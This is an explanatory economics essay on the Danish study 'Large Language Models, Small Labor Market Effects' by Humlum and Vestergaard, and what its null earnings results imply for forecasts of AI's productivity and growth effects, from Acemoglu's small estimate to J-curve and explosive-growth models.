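# What Anders Humlum's Danish Evidence Implies for Forecasts of AI's Economic Impact

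## What did the Danish study find, and what could it not measure?

The economists Anders Humlum of the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business and Emilie Vestergaard of the University of Copenhagen study how AI chatbots such as ChatGPT affect workers in Denmark. Late in 2024 they surveyed about 25,000 people in occupations where chatbots are useful, and linked the answers to official monthly records of each person's earnings and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, they could find no effect of chatbots on either. They published *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* in May 2025. A March 2026 revision, retitled *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, includes more recent records.

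Forecasters had wanted data of this kind because most earlier evidence came from trials on single tasks. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang had found that ChatGPT cut the time for professional writing tasks by 37%. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond had measured a 15% productivity gain among support agents with an AI assistant. Humlum and Vestergaard describe the gains in such trials as "often exceeding 15%". Nobody knew whether people in ordinary jobs gained as much, or whether any gain affected their pay or how many staff their employers wanted. Forecasts varied widely as a result. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, thought half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years, while the economist Daron Acemoglu expected a very small rise in productivity over a decade.

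### How the comparison works

The study covers eleven kinds of job: software development, IT support, marketing, journalism, teaching, legal work, accounting, financial advice, human resources, customer support and general office work. All are exposed occupations, meaning that AI chatbots could technically speed up some of their tasks, whether or not anyone in them uses chatbots. Together they account for about 20% of all hours and earnings in Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard chose them because they expected effects to appear there first and most strongly.

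Statistics Denmark can reach every Dane through a digital mailbox, which it used to invite 115,000 workers to a survey in late 2023 and to send another 115,000 invitations a year later. It chose workplaces at random and invited the relevant staff in each, so that the economists could compare employers as well as individuals. In 2024, about 24,800 people, or 22% of those invited, gave complete answers that could be linked to the records. A response rate that low could bias the results if people with strong views on AI were more likely to answer. To check, Humlum and Vestergaard randomly varied the prize for taking part, from 1,000 to 10,000 kroner. Larger prizes attracted more people, but they reported much the same use of chatbots as the other respondents.

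Chatbot users whose employers encouraged the tools earned about 9% more than comparable workers who had neither used a chatbot nor received such encouragement. For users without an encouraging employer, the premium was about 4%. Pay records show that both premiums already existed in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT existed, because the people who took up chatbots already earned more. A survey alone would have misleadingly suggested that chatbots raised their pay. Humlum and Vestergaard compare this with the pay premium that the economist Alan Krueger found for computer users in the 1980s, a finding that John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke later criticised on similar grounds.

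Their remedy is difference-in-differences, a method that compares how an outcome changed for a group that took up a technology with how it changed for a similar group that did not. In its simplest form the calculation is:

effect = (change for adopters since November 2022) − (change for non-adopters since November 2022)

An adopter is a worker who has used AI chatbots for work or, in the comparison of employers, a workplace that encourages their use. If adopters were 9% ahead before ChatGPT launched in November 2022 and are still 9% ahead two years later, the effect is zero. The regression makes this comparison month by month between people in the same occupation, and adjusts for age, gender and labour market experience.

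The comparison assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel trends if chatbots had never arrived. Humlum and Vestergaard can check this only for the years before the launch, when they find that adopters' earnings were already growing slightly faster. Their main estimates subtract that earlier trend. They also get the same result when they use only the differences in chatbot use that come from employers' policies, which are less likely to depend on how any one employee's career is going.

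### Stable pay, changing tasks

The estimated effects on earnings, hourly wages and hours are all close to zero, and the margin of error excludes average effects larger than 2%. This result, known as a precise null, is much more informative than finding no effect in a small sample, where the margin of error can easily be too wide to rule out a large one.

Humlum and Vestergaard find no change in earnings even among daily users, people who had started by 2023, or people who reported saving more than an hour on each day of use. They also find no change among employees whose firms encouraged chatbot use and provided a company chatbot and training. These results suggest that casual users are not hiding an effect by diluting the average. When asked directly, 97.7% of users said chatbots had not affected their earnings.

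The null results are less precise for individual occupations. In the 2025 version, the estimates for each occupation could generally rule out only effects above 6%, which is about the share of time that marketing professionals and software developers say they save. The study could therefore have missed a modest effect in one or two occupations.

The study found the same stability at the workplace level. About 43% of workers said their employer encouraged chatbots, and 6% reported a ban. Total hours changed no differently at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others, again to within 2%. Wage bills and the pace of hiring and departures showed no difference either. The same was true for the youngest workers, a finding that later became part of the dispute over entry-level jobs.

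One explanation is that the gains were small to begin with. The 2025 version puts average time savings, the share of working hours that chatbot users say the tools save them, at 2.8%. In the revision the figure is 3.0%, with a range from 0.7% for teachers to 6.1% for marketing professionals. Humlum and Vestergaard give several reasons why this falls so far short of the trials:

- The trials concentrated on the occupations that gain most.
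- The typical user opened a chatbot only every third or fourth working day, and even on those days saved 6–7% of the time.
- Many people worked without the training and support that participants in a trial receive.

The 2.8% figure is rough because respondents chose a band of minutes and the economists assigned a value to each band, counting "more than an hour" as 90 minutes. The figure is an average over users, not over all workers in the eleven occupations.

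Of the users who reported saving time, 85% said they spent it on other job tasks, and fewer than 10% took longer breaks or more leisure. Where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, 8% of users had taken on entirely new tasks because of them, compared with about 17% where employers promoted them. Humlum and Vestergaard sorted people's descriptions of the new AI-related tasks and found that about 42% involved producing content, 35% checking AI output or enforcing rules about it, and 26% fitting the tools into existing routines. Some non-users also had new tasks. One in ten teachers who didn't use chatbots reported them, mostly because they now had to watch for and respond to students' use of AI.

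Occupational switching was the only outcome in the official records on which chatbot users and non-users diverged. To measure it, Humlum and Vestergaard track the hours each person worked over time in the occupation they held in December 2024. These hours start low and rise for people who recently entered that occupation. By the end of 2024, they had risen by about 4% of a full-time job more for chatbot users than for non-users. The two groups had followed similar trends before ChatGPT and drifted apart steadily afterwards. The link between chatbot use and switching is strongest in IT support and, to a lesser degree, office work, where newcomers need no licence and can choose their own tools. It is absent among teachers and accountants, who need years of prior education.

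Users who changed occupation also saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. Chatbots may have helped them get better jobs, but the comparison is with all other employed people rather than with non-users who also changed occupation, so the difference may partly reflect what anyone gains from a good move. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that the cause could also run the other way, since people new to a job may have more need of a chatbot. The 4% is their highest estimate. Their more cautious estimate, which treats part of the gradual rise as a separate trend, is 1.3%.

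### From the 2025 version to the 2026 version

The two versions report much the same facts and draw rather different lessons from them.

| | May 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pay records run to | June 2024 | December 2024 |
| Chatbot users compared with | All non-users | Non-users without employer encouragement |
| Average earnings effects excluded | Above 1% | Above 2% |
| Average time savings among users | 2.8% of hours | 3.0% of hours |
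| Savers who moved time to other tasks | 80% | 85% |

The estimates in the later version still centre on zero, so its looser bound does not mean that an effect had started to appear. The later version uses a smaller comparison group and estimates 2023 and 2024 separately, and both choices tend to widen the margin of error.

The larger change is in the interpretation. In 2025 Humlum and Vestergaard wrote that their findings "challenge narratives of imminent labor market transformation", and concluded that chatbots had had minimal impact on productivity and pay. In 2026 they put the reorganisation of work first: "Technological change reshapes work well before it surfaces in earnings or hours." They compare this to the early part of a productivity J-curve, in which measured gains lag behind investment. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, a digest from RFBerlin, the institute that published the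 revision, Humlum writes that the changes "have not yet surfaced in workers' paychecks". The word "yet" implies that they will surface later, a conjecture that six more months of flat earnings cannot establish.

The two versions of the paper share a listing at the National Bureau of Economic Research, which circulates it in the United States. The bureau now lists it as Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, so a reference to the 2025 working paper can lead to the 2026 abstract.

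### What a forecaster cannot learn from it

Most forecasts of AI's economic effect try to estimate growth in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. The Danish study did not measure output. Humlum and Vestergaard had firm accounts only up to 2022, so they estimated chatbots' effects only on pay, hours and jobs. Their evidence on productivity comes from workers' own reports of time saved, which they accept may be too high. Flat pay does not rule out a productivity gain, because firms may keep the gain instead of passing it on to their staff. Nevertheless, according to the episode notes to Chicago Booth Review's *Why AI Isn't Boosting the Economy* (2025), a podcast with Humlum, the research documents "paltry effects" on company earnings and economic growth, neither of which the data cover.

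Difference-in-differences also cannot detect an effect that is the same for users and non-users. If chatbots had cut pay by 3% for everyone in marketing, the estimated effect would have been zero. Economists call this unobserved common effect the "missing intercept", and Humlum and Vestergaard try to bound it in several ways. The eleven occupations kept a stable share of national hours and earnings. Non-users at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did about as well as non-users elsewhere, and 99.5% of non-users said that chatbots had not affected their earnings.

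They also build a model of competing firms in which chatbots can affect non-users only by first changing what adopters earn or how many people adopting firms employ. Every term in the model's formula for the common effect on pay is a multiple of one of those two measured effects. Both are close to zero, so the model's estimate of the common effect is too.

These checks make a large hidden effect unlikely, but they are weaker evidence than the main estimates. A 2% fall in pay across all eleven occupations would lower their share of national earnings only from 20% to about 19.7%, which is hard to tell from ordinary variation. Humlum and Vestergaard also assume in their model that chatbots matter only when a firm's own workers use them. The model therefore leaves out a client who drafts a contract with ChatGPT instead of calling a lawyer, and a firm that stops hiring because it expects AI to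 improve. Humlum and Vestergaard themselves say the second case would bias their estimates towards zero.

Everyone invited to the 2024 survey held a job in one of the eleven occupations that June, so the comparison of users with non-users also missed anyone whom AI had already pushed out. To include them, the economists used the records to follow everyone who had worked at the surveyed workplaces before ChatGPT, even if they later left. Those from workplaces that encouraged chatbot use lost no more hours than those from other workplaces.

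Denmark is only one small country, but it is a reasonable place to look for effects. Its workers took up chatbots about as quickly as Americans did, its employers can hire and fire cheaply, and most workers in the study negotiate pay every year. However, collective agreements cover 81% of Danish employees and largely fix teachers' wages centrally, so pay could respond faster elsewhere. Rigid wages don't seem to be the main explanation, though, because the study also found no effect among software developers, who negotiate their pay almost entirely with their firms.

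For forecasts, the study's most important limit is probably the technology it covered. The survey asked about the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, which acted only when a person typed a request, and about 80% of users relied on ChatGPT. The AI agents of 2026 can carry out long tasks with little prompting, and an employer might use them to replace staff, not just assist them. The Danish estimates provide no direct evidence about that. The records also stop in December 2024. *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, by Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), three economists at the Danish central bank, uses data to late 2025 and finds that small firms that adopted AI in 2023 have since hired less.

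## Does the study support small estimates such as Daron Acemoglu's?

The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise US total factor productivity by less than 1% over ten years. The time Danish workers said chatbots saved them in late 2024 is roughly in line with that pace, if most of that time turned into output. But the study cannot show that the pace will stay slow. Other economists put different numbers into Acemoglu's formula and get gains ten or more times as large, mainly because they expect AI to take on far more tasks.

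### How Acemoglu reaches 0.66%

Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, treats the economy as a collection of tasks done by people or machines. He uses a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978 to calculate how savings on individual tasks affect productivity in the whole economy. If tasks accounting for 5% of GDP become 10% cheaper to carry out, economy-wide productivity rises by 5% × 10%, or 0.5%. Workers and money will also move between tasks as prices change, but in a competitive economy they are already close to their best use, so small shifts add almost nothing. The theorem is reliable only for small improvements.

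Acemoglu's version of the formula is:

TFP gain = share of GDP in tasks that AI affects × average cost saving in those tasks

He builds each of the two terms from two inputs:

- **Exposed tasks, 20%.** Eloundou and colleagues had asked GPT-4 to rate about 19,000 job tasks by how much of each one AI could do. Acemoglu counts the tasks that scored above half and weights occupations by their total wages.
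- **Exposed tasks where AI pays for itself within ten years, 23%.** This comes from Svanberg and colleagues, who studied only computer vision.
- **Labour costs saved, 27%.** Acemoglu averages the savings in Noy and Zhang's writing trial and in Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's study of support agents, which he puts at 40% and 14%.
- **Labour's share of costs, 53.5%.** AI saves on labour but not on buildings or machinery, so the saving in total costs is smaller than the saving in labour costs.

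AI therefore affects 20% × 23% = 4.6% of tasks and saves 27% × 53.5% = 14.4% of their cost. Multiplying the two gives a TFP gain of about 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year.

The 23% is probably the weakest input. Acemoglu had no such estimate for language models, so he extended the computer vision figure to all exposed tasks, and admits that this is "not an innocuous step". He finds that his result would change much only if AI affected a larger share of tasks. Raising the 23% to 30% brings the total to about 0.9%.

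Acemoglu then lowers the estimate because the trials covered tasks that AI learns easily. In an easy task, such as writing a standard piece of code, anyone can check whether the result works. Finding the cause of a persistent cough is harder, since many things could matter and AI has no large collection of confirmed diagnoses to learn from. Acemoglu classifies about 27% of exposed work as hard and assumes that AI will save 7% of labour costs there, half the saving measured among support agents. The 7% is little more than a guess, because nobody had measured savings on hard tasks. These assumptions lower the ten-year TFP gain to 0.53%. GDP would rise by more, roughly 0.9–1.6%, depending on how much firms invest in response.

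Acemoglu has kept to these numbers. His 2024 working paper gave 0.71%, or 0.55% after accounting for hard tasks, slightly more than the journal version. *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, a Fortune interview from June (Lichtenberg, 2026), still gives Acemoglu's estimate as roughly 0.55%, with about 5% of tasks automated. The MIT Stone Center, which Acemoglu co-directs, also keeps the 0.66% in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator it last updated in November 2026.

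### What the estimate leaves out

Acemoglu lists four ways AI could raise productivity and counts two in his estimate: automating tasks, and helping people with the tasks they keep. He leaves out improvements to work that machines already do, because he thinks generative AI mostly affects other tasks. He also leaves out new tasks and products, including new ways of organising a business, although he accepts that these could matter more than the cost savings. Some new products, such as manipulative advertising, would raise GDP while making people worse off.

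The formula also leaves out faster scientific research. In 2024, Acemoglu judged large advances of that kind unlikely within ten years. That is a forecast about AI's abilities, which the formula does not test. He told Lichtenberg that very large gains from automation would need "something close to AGI", meaning AI that can do essentially everything people can, and he doubts that it is near.

Accounting for other omissions would lower the estimate. Small firms may be slow to adopt AI, and reorganising work around it costs money. Acemoglu therefore regards 0.66% as a likely upper bound. Some readers found the estimate implausibly low. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a Marginal Revolution blog post about the working paper, described 0.71 percentage points as plausible for an increase in TFP growth, but not for the total over a decade.

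### Why flat pay does not mean flat productivity

The Danish null result for earnings gives little support to Acemoglu's estimate, because his estimate concerns output, which is only loosely linked to pay. In the 2025 version of their paper, Humlum and Vestergaard estimate that only 3–7% of a worker's productivity gain passes through to that worker's pay. On that estimate, a Dane who earns 40,000 kroner a month and saves 2.8% of working time would earn about 35 to 80 kroner more a month, a raise too small for any survey of this size to detect.

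The null result rules out full pass-through, which would have raised users' pay by nearly 3%, but it leaves room for some partial pass-through. The 2025 margin of error excludes earnings effects above 1%, so workers could have received about a third of the gain without the study detecting it. With the wider margin in the 2026 version, they could have received two thirds.

Such low pass-through has several possible explanations, with different implications for productivity. If workers overstate the time they save, productivity rose by less than 2.8%, and the true pass-through is higher than it looks. But the productivity gain could be as large as workers say and pay could still be flat. Employers may keep the gain as profit or pass it on to customers through lower prices. Workers may also value a chatbot as a perk that makes the job easier, which reduces employers' need to offer raises.

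Acemoglu's model also implies that pay responds weakly to productivity. When people get faster at a task, the task becomes cheaper, and the lower price cancels much of the benefit to their wages. How much depends on how easily one task can replace another in production, for which Acemoglu uses an estimate that Humlum published in 2021. With that estimate and a capital share of 40%, a 1% rise in workers' productivity lifts wages by only about 0.2% if the capital stock does not change. This figure is for wages across the economy, while the Danish pass-through compares individual workers, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. Still, if Acemoglu's model is right, flat wages are not evidence that productivity is flat.

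### Converting the Danish time savings into productivity

The reported time savings are a better guide to productivity than pay. The following calculation is illustrative and does not come from the study. The eleven occupations account for about 20% of Danish working hours. Among typical workers in these occupations, 83% had used chatbots for work if their employer encouraged it, and 47% had if not. About 43% of workers had such encouragement, so the average share who had used chatbots is close to 60%. Users saved an average of 2.8% of their hours.

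Hours saved = 20% × 60% × 2.8% ≈ 0.34% of all hours

TFP gain = 0.34% × labour share of 0.6 ≈ 0.2%

Spread evenly, Acemoglu's estimate of 0.66% over ten years comes to 0.13% over two years, and his lower estimate comes to 0.11%. The Danish figure for the two years after ChatGPT's launch is about one and a half times his main estimate, which is a close match given how rough both numbers are. Part of the resemblance is accidental, however, because Acemoglu's 20% is a share of American tasks, while the Danish 20% is the share of hours in eleven occupations that Humlum and Vestergaard chose to study.

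The result also depends on how much of the saved time became output. The gain matches Acemoglu's pace if about two thirds of it did, and falls to 0.1%, slightly below his pace, if only half did. Most Danes who saved time said they used it for other job tasks, which suggests that a good deal of it became output. But we can't tell from this how many of the saved hours went into those tasks, or how valuable the tasks were.

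Even useful extra work may not raise output much if another step delays the whole job. *AI Economics* (2026), which compares Acemoglu's forecast with one by economists at Anthropic, gives the example of a lawyer who drafts twice as fast but still has to wait for client meetings, reviews and court dates.

The 0.2% figure may also be too low, because the illustration assumes that chatbots saved no time outside the eleven occupations and leaves out any improvement in the quality of work. If workers in other exposed jobs used chatbots just as much, the total could be several times larger.

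National statistics cannot settle whether estimates this small are right, because a gain of 0.1% a year is hard to distinguish from the normal variation in productivity growth. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper mostly completed in June, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that AI's effect on aggregate U.S. productivity growth still appears small. They also find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

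### Why the same formula can give much larger gains

In April, Denmark's central bank published *Kunstig intelligens kan løfte produktiviteten i dansk økonomi* (Abildgren and Jensen, 2026), which applies Acemoglu's approach to the country that Humlum and Vestergaard studied. It estimates that AI could add between 0.1 and 1.0 percentage points a year to Danish TFP growth over a decade. Danish TFP has grown by about 0.5% a year recently, so the top of the range would triple the growth rate. Abildgren and Jensen stress the uncertainty, and the bank's latest three-year forecast includes no separate contribution from AI.

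Their range comes from varying three inputs. The first is the share of Danish work exposed to AI, which is 61% if they count every job that scores above average on an index of AI exposure, and 39% if they count only the top quarter of jobs. The other two are the share of exposed tasks in which AI pays for itself (23–80%) and the share of labour costs it saves where firms use it (27–40%). For both, they use the lowest and highest values from a review by the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel.

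Aghion and Bunel's own central estimate, which the MIT Stone Center presents alongside Acemoglu's, lies between the two ends. The table compares these forecasts with the Danish illustration. For the forecasts, the labour saved each year is the share of tasks affected multiplied by the labour saved in those tasks, divided by ten. For Denmark, it is 0.34% divided by two.

| | Tasks affected | Labour cost saved in them | Labour saved each year | Extra TFP growth a year |
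|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% × 23% = 4.6% | 27% | 0.12% | 0.07 points |
| Danish illustration | – | – | 0.17% | 0.1 points |
| Abildgren and Jensen, low | 39% × 23% = 9% | 27% | 0.24% | 0.1 points |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% × 50% = 30% | 40% | 1.2% | 0.7 points |
| Abildgren and Jensen, high | 61% × 80% = 49% | 40% | 2.0% | 1.0 points |

The forecasts differ mostly because they assume different shares of tasks affected. The share in the highest forecast is more than ten times Acemoglu's, while the assumed saving per task is only one and a half times his. Within the central bank's range, the estimate depends most on the share of exposed tasks where AI pays for itself.

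The Danish survey does not measure that share. A 2.8% time saving could mean that a chatbot cut the time for a tenth of a user's work by 27%, or for a fifth of it by 14%. Humlum and Vestergaard observe only the combined effect, and only for 2024 chatbots. Whether AI will pay for itself in 23% or 80% of exposed tasks ten years later depends on its future cost and abilities.

The survey does show that Denmark started far below the high forecasts. To reach the top of the central bank's range, AI would have to save about 2% more labour every year for ten years. That annual increase is almost six times the illustration's total for the first two years. Applying the same chatbot use and time savings to all the work that Abildgren and Jensen count as exposed would raise the Danish figure to about 0.5% a year, only a quarter of what the high scenario requires. Savings would therefore have to accelerate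 sharply, either because AI improves or because firms use it for much more of their work. Abildgren and Jensen cite the Danish saving of 2.8% as a warning against applying trial results to the whole economy, but their scenarios use the much larger savings reported in the literature.

Ali Merali, an economist at Yale, changes a different assumption in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025). Acemoglu holds the saving per task fixed, but Merali lets it grow as AI models improve. Merali randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to do professional tasks with one of thirteen language models or with none. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average. Each additional year of progress in the models cut the time for a task by about 8%. Merali attributes 56% of that improvement to the greater computing power used in training and 44% to better algorithms. Applying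 these results in Acemoglu's framework, Merali estimates that continued progress could raise US productivity by about 20% over a decade.

An 8% cut every year for ten years would reduce the time for a task by more than half. But if AI affected only 4.6% of tasks, as Acemoglu assumes, the formula would give a gain of at most about 2.5%, even if labour costs in those tasks fell to zero. The 20% estimate therefore also depends on AI reaching a much larger part of the economy.

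Some of the experiment's results are reasons for caution. The gains were much smaller on tasks that required several steps with outside tools, such as making a spreadsheet chart and emailing it, than on analysis and writing. Merali notes that participants had only a basic chat interface, so the experiment may understate what current AI can do on such tasks. More powerful models produced better work on their own, but the people who used them did not hand in better work. Merali suggests that these users stopped once the result was good enough.

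We can't use the Danish data to test the 8% a year, because the 2.8% comes from a single round of the survey. But Merali's participants had a chatbot available for a task chosen to suit the experiment, while typical Danish users opened one only occasionally. Even large improvements in the models will add little to total hours saved if people keep using AI that rarely, though the savings could grow faster than 8% a year if better models lead people to use AI for more of their work.

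## Can small early effects be followed by large ones?

Large effects have followed small early ones before. Factories had electric motors and offices had computers for many years before productivity growth picked up, and some economists expect AI to follow the same course. But a delayed gain is not necessarily enormous. Forecasts of transformative growth, meaning economic growth several times faster than today's, depend on the further claim that AI will eventually do most work, including research.

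### The delay with electricity and computers

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David proposed an explanation for this "Solow paradox" by pointing out that electricity had been just as slow to raise productivity. The first central power stations opened in London and New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share did not reach half until about 1920. Total factor productivity in manufacturing barely grew in the 1910s, then rose by around 5% a year in the 1920s.

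Much of the delay came from the factory buildings. A steam-powered factory drove all its machines from one engine through shafts and belts, so owners stacked the machines on several floors close to the engine. The first owners to electrify often just replaced the engine with a large electric motor, which saved little. The big savings came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then build on a single floor and arrange the machines in the order of the work. Few owners rebuilt while their old buildings were still usable.

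Computers eventually raised productivity growth too. Output per hour in the United States grew by about 1.5% a year from 1973 to 1995 and by almost 3% a year over the following decade. Growth then slowed again, so the increase was little more than one percentage point a year and lasted about ten years.

### How a J-curve arises

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson developed a theory of measurement from this history in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). When a firm adopts a technology with many uses, its staff spend time redesigning processes, training each other and experimenting. That work is an investment, like building a factory, but national accounts mostly leave it out because nobody sells the result. Measured productivity is therefore too low while the firm is investing and too high once the investment pays off.

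A hypothetical firm has 100 employees, each producing $100,000 of services a year. It introduces AI, which makes employees 3% faster at serving customers, and assigns five of them to work full time on reorganisation. When they finish, all 100 serve customers again, 10% faster than before the firm introduced AI.

| | Before AI | During reorganisation | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees serving customers | 100 | 95 | 100 |
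| Output of each | $100,000 | $103,000 | $110,000 |
| Measured output | $10.0m | $9.8m | $11.0m |
| Uncounted investment | – | $0.5m | – |
| Output including the investment | $10.0m | $10.3m | $11.0m |

Measured output per employee first falls by 2.2% and then rises by 12.4%. If statisticians valued the reorganisation at what those five people would otherwise have produced, they would record a rise of 3.0% followed by one of 6.8%. Measured growth is wrong only when the amount of reorganisation changes. If the firm kept five people on it every year, measured output would stay too low but would grow at the right rate.

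Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimate that US total factor productivity would have been 15.9% above its official level by the end of 2017 if the measure had counted the investments that accompanied computers and software.

### Do the Danish data fit?

Humlum and Vestergaard see signs of such a dip in Denmark, where employers had invested in training, integration and oversight with no visible effect on earnings or hours. About 26% of the new AI-related tasks in the survey were integration work, such as building chatbots into existing routines, which national accounts miss. Workers also reported larger benefits where employers had done more. In workplaces that took no steps to promote chatbots, about 7% of workers used them daily. Where employers combined encouragement with a company chatbot and training, 28% did, and 19% reported saving more than an hour a day. The J-curve predicts this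 pattern if a tool is worth little until the firm adapts to it, but the same pattern would appear if employers invested most where chatbots were already useful.

But the integration work looks too small to hide much of a gain. To cancel out a 3% time saving, reorganisation would have to take up 2.9% of users' hours. Where employers promoted chatbots, about 17% of users had new AI-related tasks. If 26% of those users were doing integration work, they made up only 4.4% of all users, and each would have had to spend about two thirds of the working week on it. This rough calculation leaves out managers and outside consultants, who may have done much of the reorganising. Counting the people who check AI output would add little support for the J-curve explanation, because checking continues for as long as the firm uses AI.

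A bigger difficulty is that the J-curve describes output, while the study measured pay and hours. We would expect flat pay whether Danish firms were in the curve's dip, had already passed it, or were gaining nothing.

More direct evidence comes from American manufacturing. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), Kristina McElheran and colleagues found that manufacturers who adopted AI lost productivity at first and shed workers, but the earliest adopters that survived later grew faster. The study covered industrial uses of AI, not chatbots, and Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbot use show no comparable fall in employment.

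If economists can choose any length for the dip, they can explain away any early null result. Electricity took about forty years, so by that precedent a null result in 2034 would not count against the theory. To be testable, the theory needs a date by which the supposed gain should appear, and evidence that firms are now putting enough hours and money into reorganisation to hide it. A reasonable prediction is that by about 2029, Danish workplaces that promoted chatbots in 2024 should produce measurably more per employee than similar workplaces that did not. The five years are a judgement, but a generous one for software that needs no new buildings. Humlum and Vestergaard could make this comparison once they have more recent company accounts. They would also need to follow the years in between, since late adopters may catch up.

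### Firm surveys and US productivity in 2026

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69% of the firms used AI, but 89% reported no effect on productivity over the previous three years, and the average effect was 0.29%. Over the next three years, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% on average, almost five times as much, and by 2.3% in the United States. The survey now runs twice a year, so the answers from around the end of 2028 will show whether executives think the larger gain has arrived.

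These are opinions, though well-informed ones. Yotzov and colleagues show that executives on their US and British panels predict their own sales and employment a year ahead fairly accurately, but separating out AI's contribution over three years is much harder. The survey also could not measure a very large effect. Executives chose from five bands, and the economists counted every gain above 5% as 7.5%, so a firm that expected to double its output per employee would be counted as expecting a 7.5% gain. Few firms can have expected so much, since only 12% chose the top band and 60% expected no effect.

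Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 734 executives, also describe a productivity paradox and think the likely cause is a delay before revenue arrives. Their other findings fit the J-curve less well. Most firms have adopted AI only in a shallow way, mainly through subscriptions, and the typical firm has added little capital per worker, unlike in earlier technology waves. Low capital investment doesn't rule out a J-curve, because the investments involved mostly aren't recorded as capital, but a firm that has only bought subscriptions has probably not redesigned much of its work.

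National statistics show no clear acceleration either. US output per hour rose by 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, and by 2.2% over the year to the second quarter, according to the bureau's August release. In March, the bureau put average annual growth over the current business cycle, which began in late 2019, at 2.2%. Productivity has therefore grown no faster recently than over a period that includes almost three years before ChatGPT. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives a higher figure because it reports growth in a single quarter, expressed as an annual rate. These quarterly figures vary widely, and the figure for the third quarter of 2025 was 5.2%.

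This evidence shows that transformative growth had not begun in the United States by September 2026. It does not refute the J-curve, since normal variation could easily hide an AI contribution of half a percentage point a year.

### How AI could make growth several times faster

Electricity and computers did not permanently make growth several times faster, so forecasters who expect that from AI need to explain why AI is different. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu give the main reason in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023). An economy can build more machines but cannot quickly add more people. If capital earns 40% of income, doubling the machines while the workforce stays the same raises output by only about 32%. If AI could do everything that workers do, the economy could in effect build workers too, by making more chips. Doubling the machines and the AI together would then double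 output, and the extra output would help pay for the next doubling.

Faster research would add to this. Ideas have become harder to find, so countries have needed more and more researchers to keep technology improving at the same pace. AI could do the work of these extra researchers, and some of its discoveries would improve AI itself. Whether this feedback accelerates progress depends on how quickly the remaining ideas get harder to find. Suppose the number of chips is fixed. If doubling the total research done so far more than doubles the research each chip can do, each doubling takes less time than the last. If it less than doubles the research each chip can do, progress slows unless firms keep adding chips.

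In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed that automated research could in principle make growth accelerate without limit. They also explained that this might not happen, because growth depends on the parts of the economy that are hardest to improve.

### Why the remaining human work matters

A simple formula shows how small gains could become very large and what could hold them back. If AI removes a share *s* of the time a job takes, and people use the freed time to do more of the same job, then:

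output gain = 1 / (1 − s)

| Share of work time removed | Output compared with before |
|---|---|
| 2.8% (Danish users in 2024) | 1.03 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

Most of the gain comes once AI does nearly all of the work, so output could barely change for years as AI steadily took over more of it, and then rise steeply. A 2.8% time saving in 2024 therefore does not rule out a huge gain later. But in the same formula, the work left to people limits the gain. If AI did half of a job instantly and for free, and people still had to do the other half, output would only double, however capable the AI became.

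The limit is higher if one task can partly replace another. With the degree of substitution that Acemoglu assumes, automating half of all tasks at no cost would quadruple output rather than double it. Timing also matters, since a tenfold increase in output would mean growth of about 26% a year if it took ten years, but less than 5% a year if it took fifty.

Research has bottlenecks too, such as experiments that take a fixed amount of time. Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026) review the recent growth models in *Bridging Distant Ideas* and find economists divided. In a 2026 model by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, tasks that improve slowly hold back growth even when AI can automate both production and research. A 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues allows runaway growth despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. The formula helps show how both could be right. The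 limit rises tenfold when the human share of the work falls from 10% to 1%, and tenfold again when it falls to 0.1%. The outcome therefore depends mainly on how fast that share shrinks and whether it stops shrinking.

In a theoretical model by Bazzichi and colleagues, AI can also slow the growth of knowledge under certain conditions. It can bring innovations so quickly that each one soon loses its market to the next, and firms may then give up on radical ideas and pursue small, safe ones.

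### When forecasters expect it

Forecasts of when AI could do most work differ by decades. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports an April and May 2026 survey about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI exists before 2100. If that happens, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance of AGI by 2039. Superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, gave 2047.

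Even AGI of this kind might not transform the economy at once. The definition allows it to cost up to five times as much as a human worker, and few firms would replace their staff at that price. People would also still do the physical work and up to a tenth of the other tasks. If that tenth took up a tenth of office workers' time, the formula would limit the gain in office work to a factor of ten.

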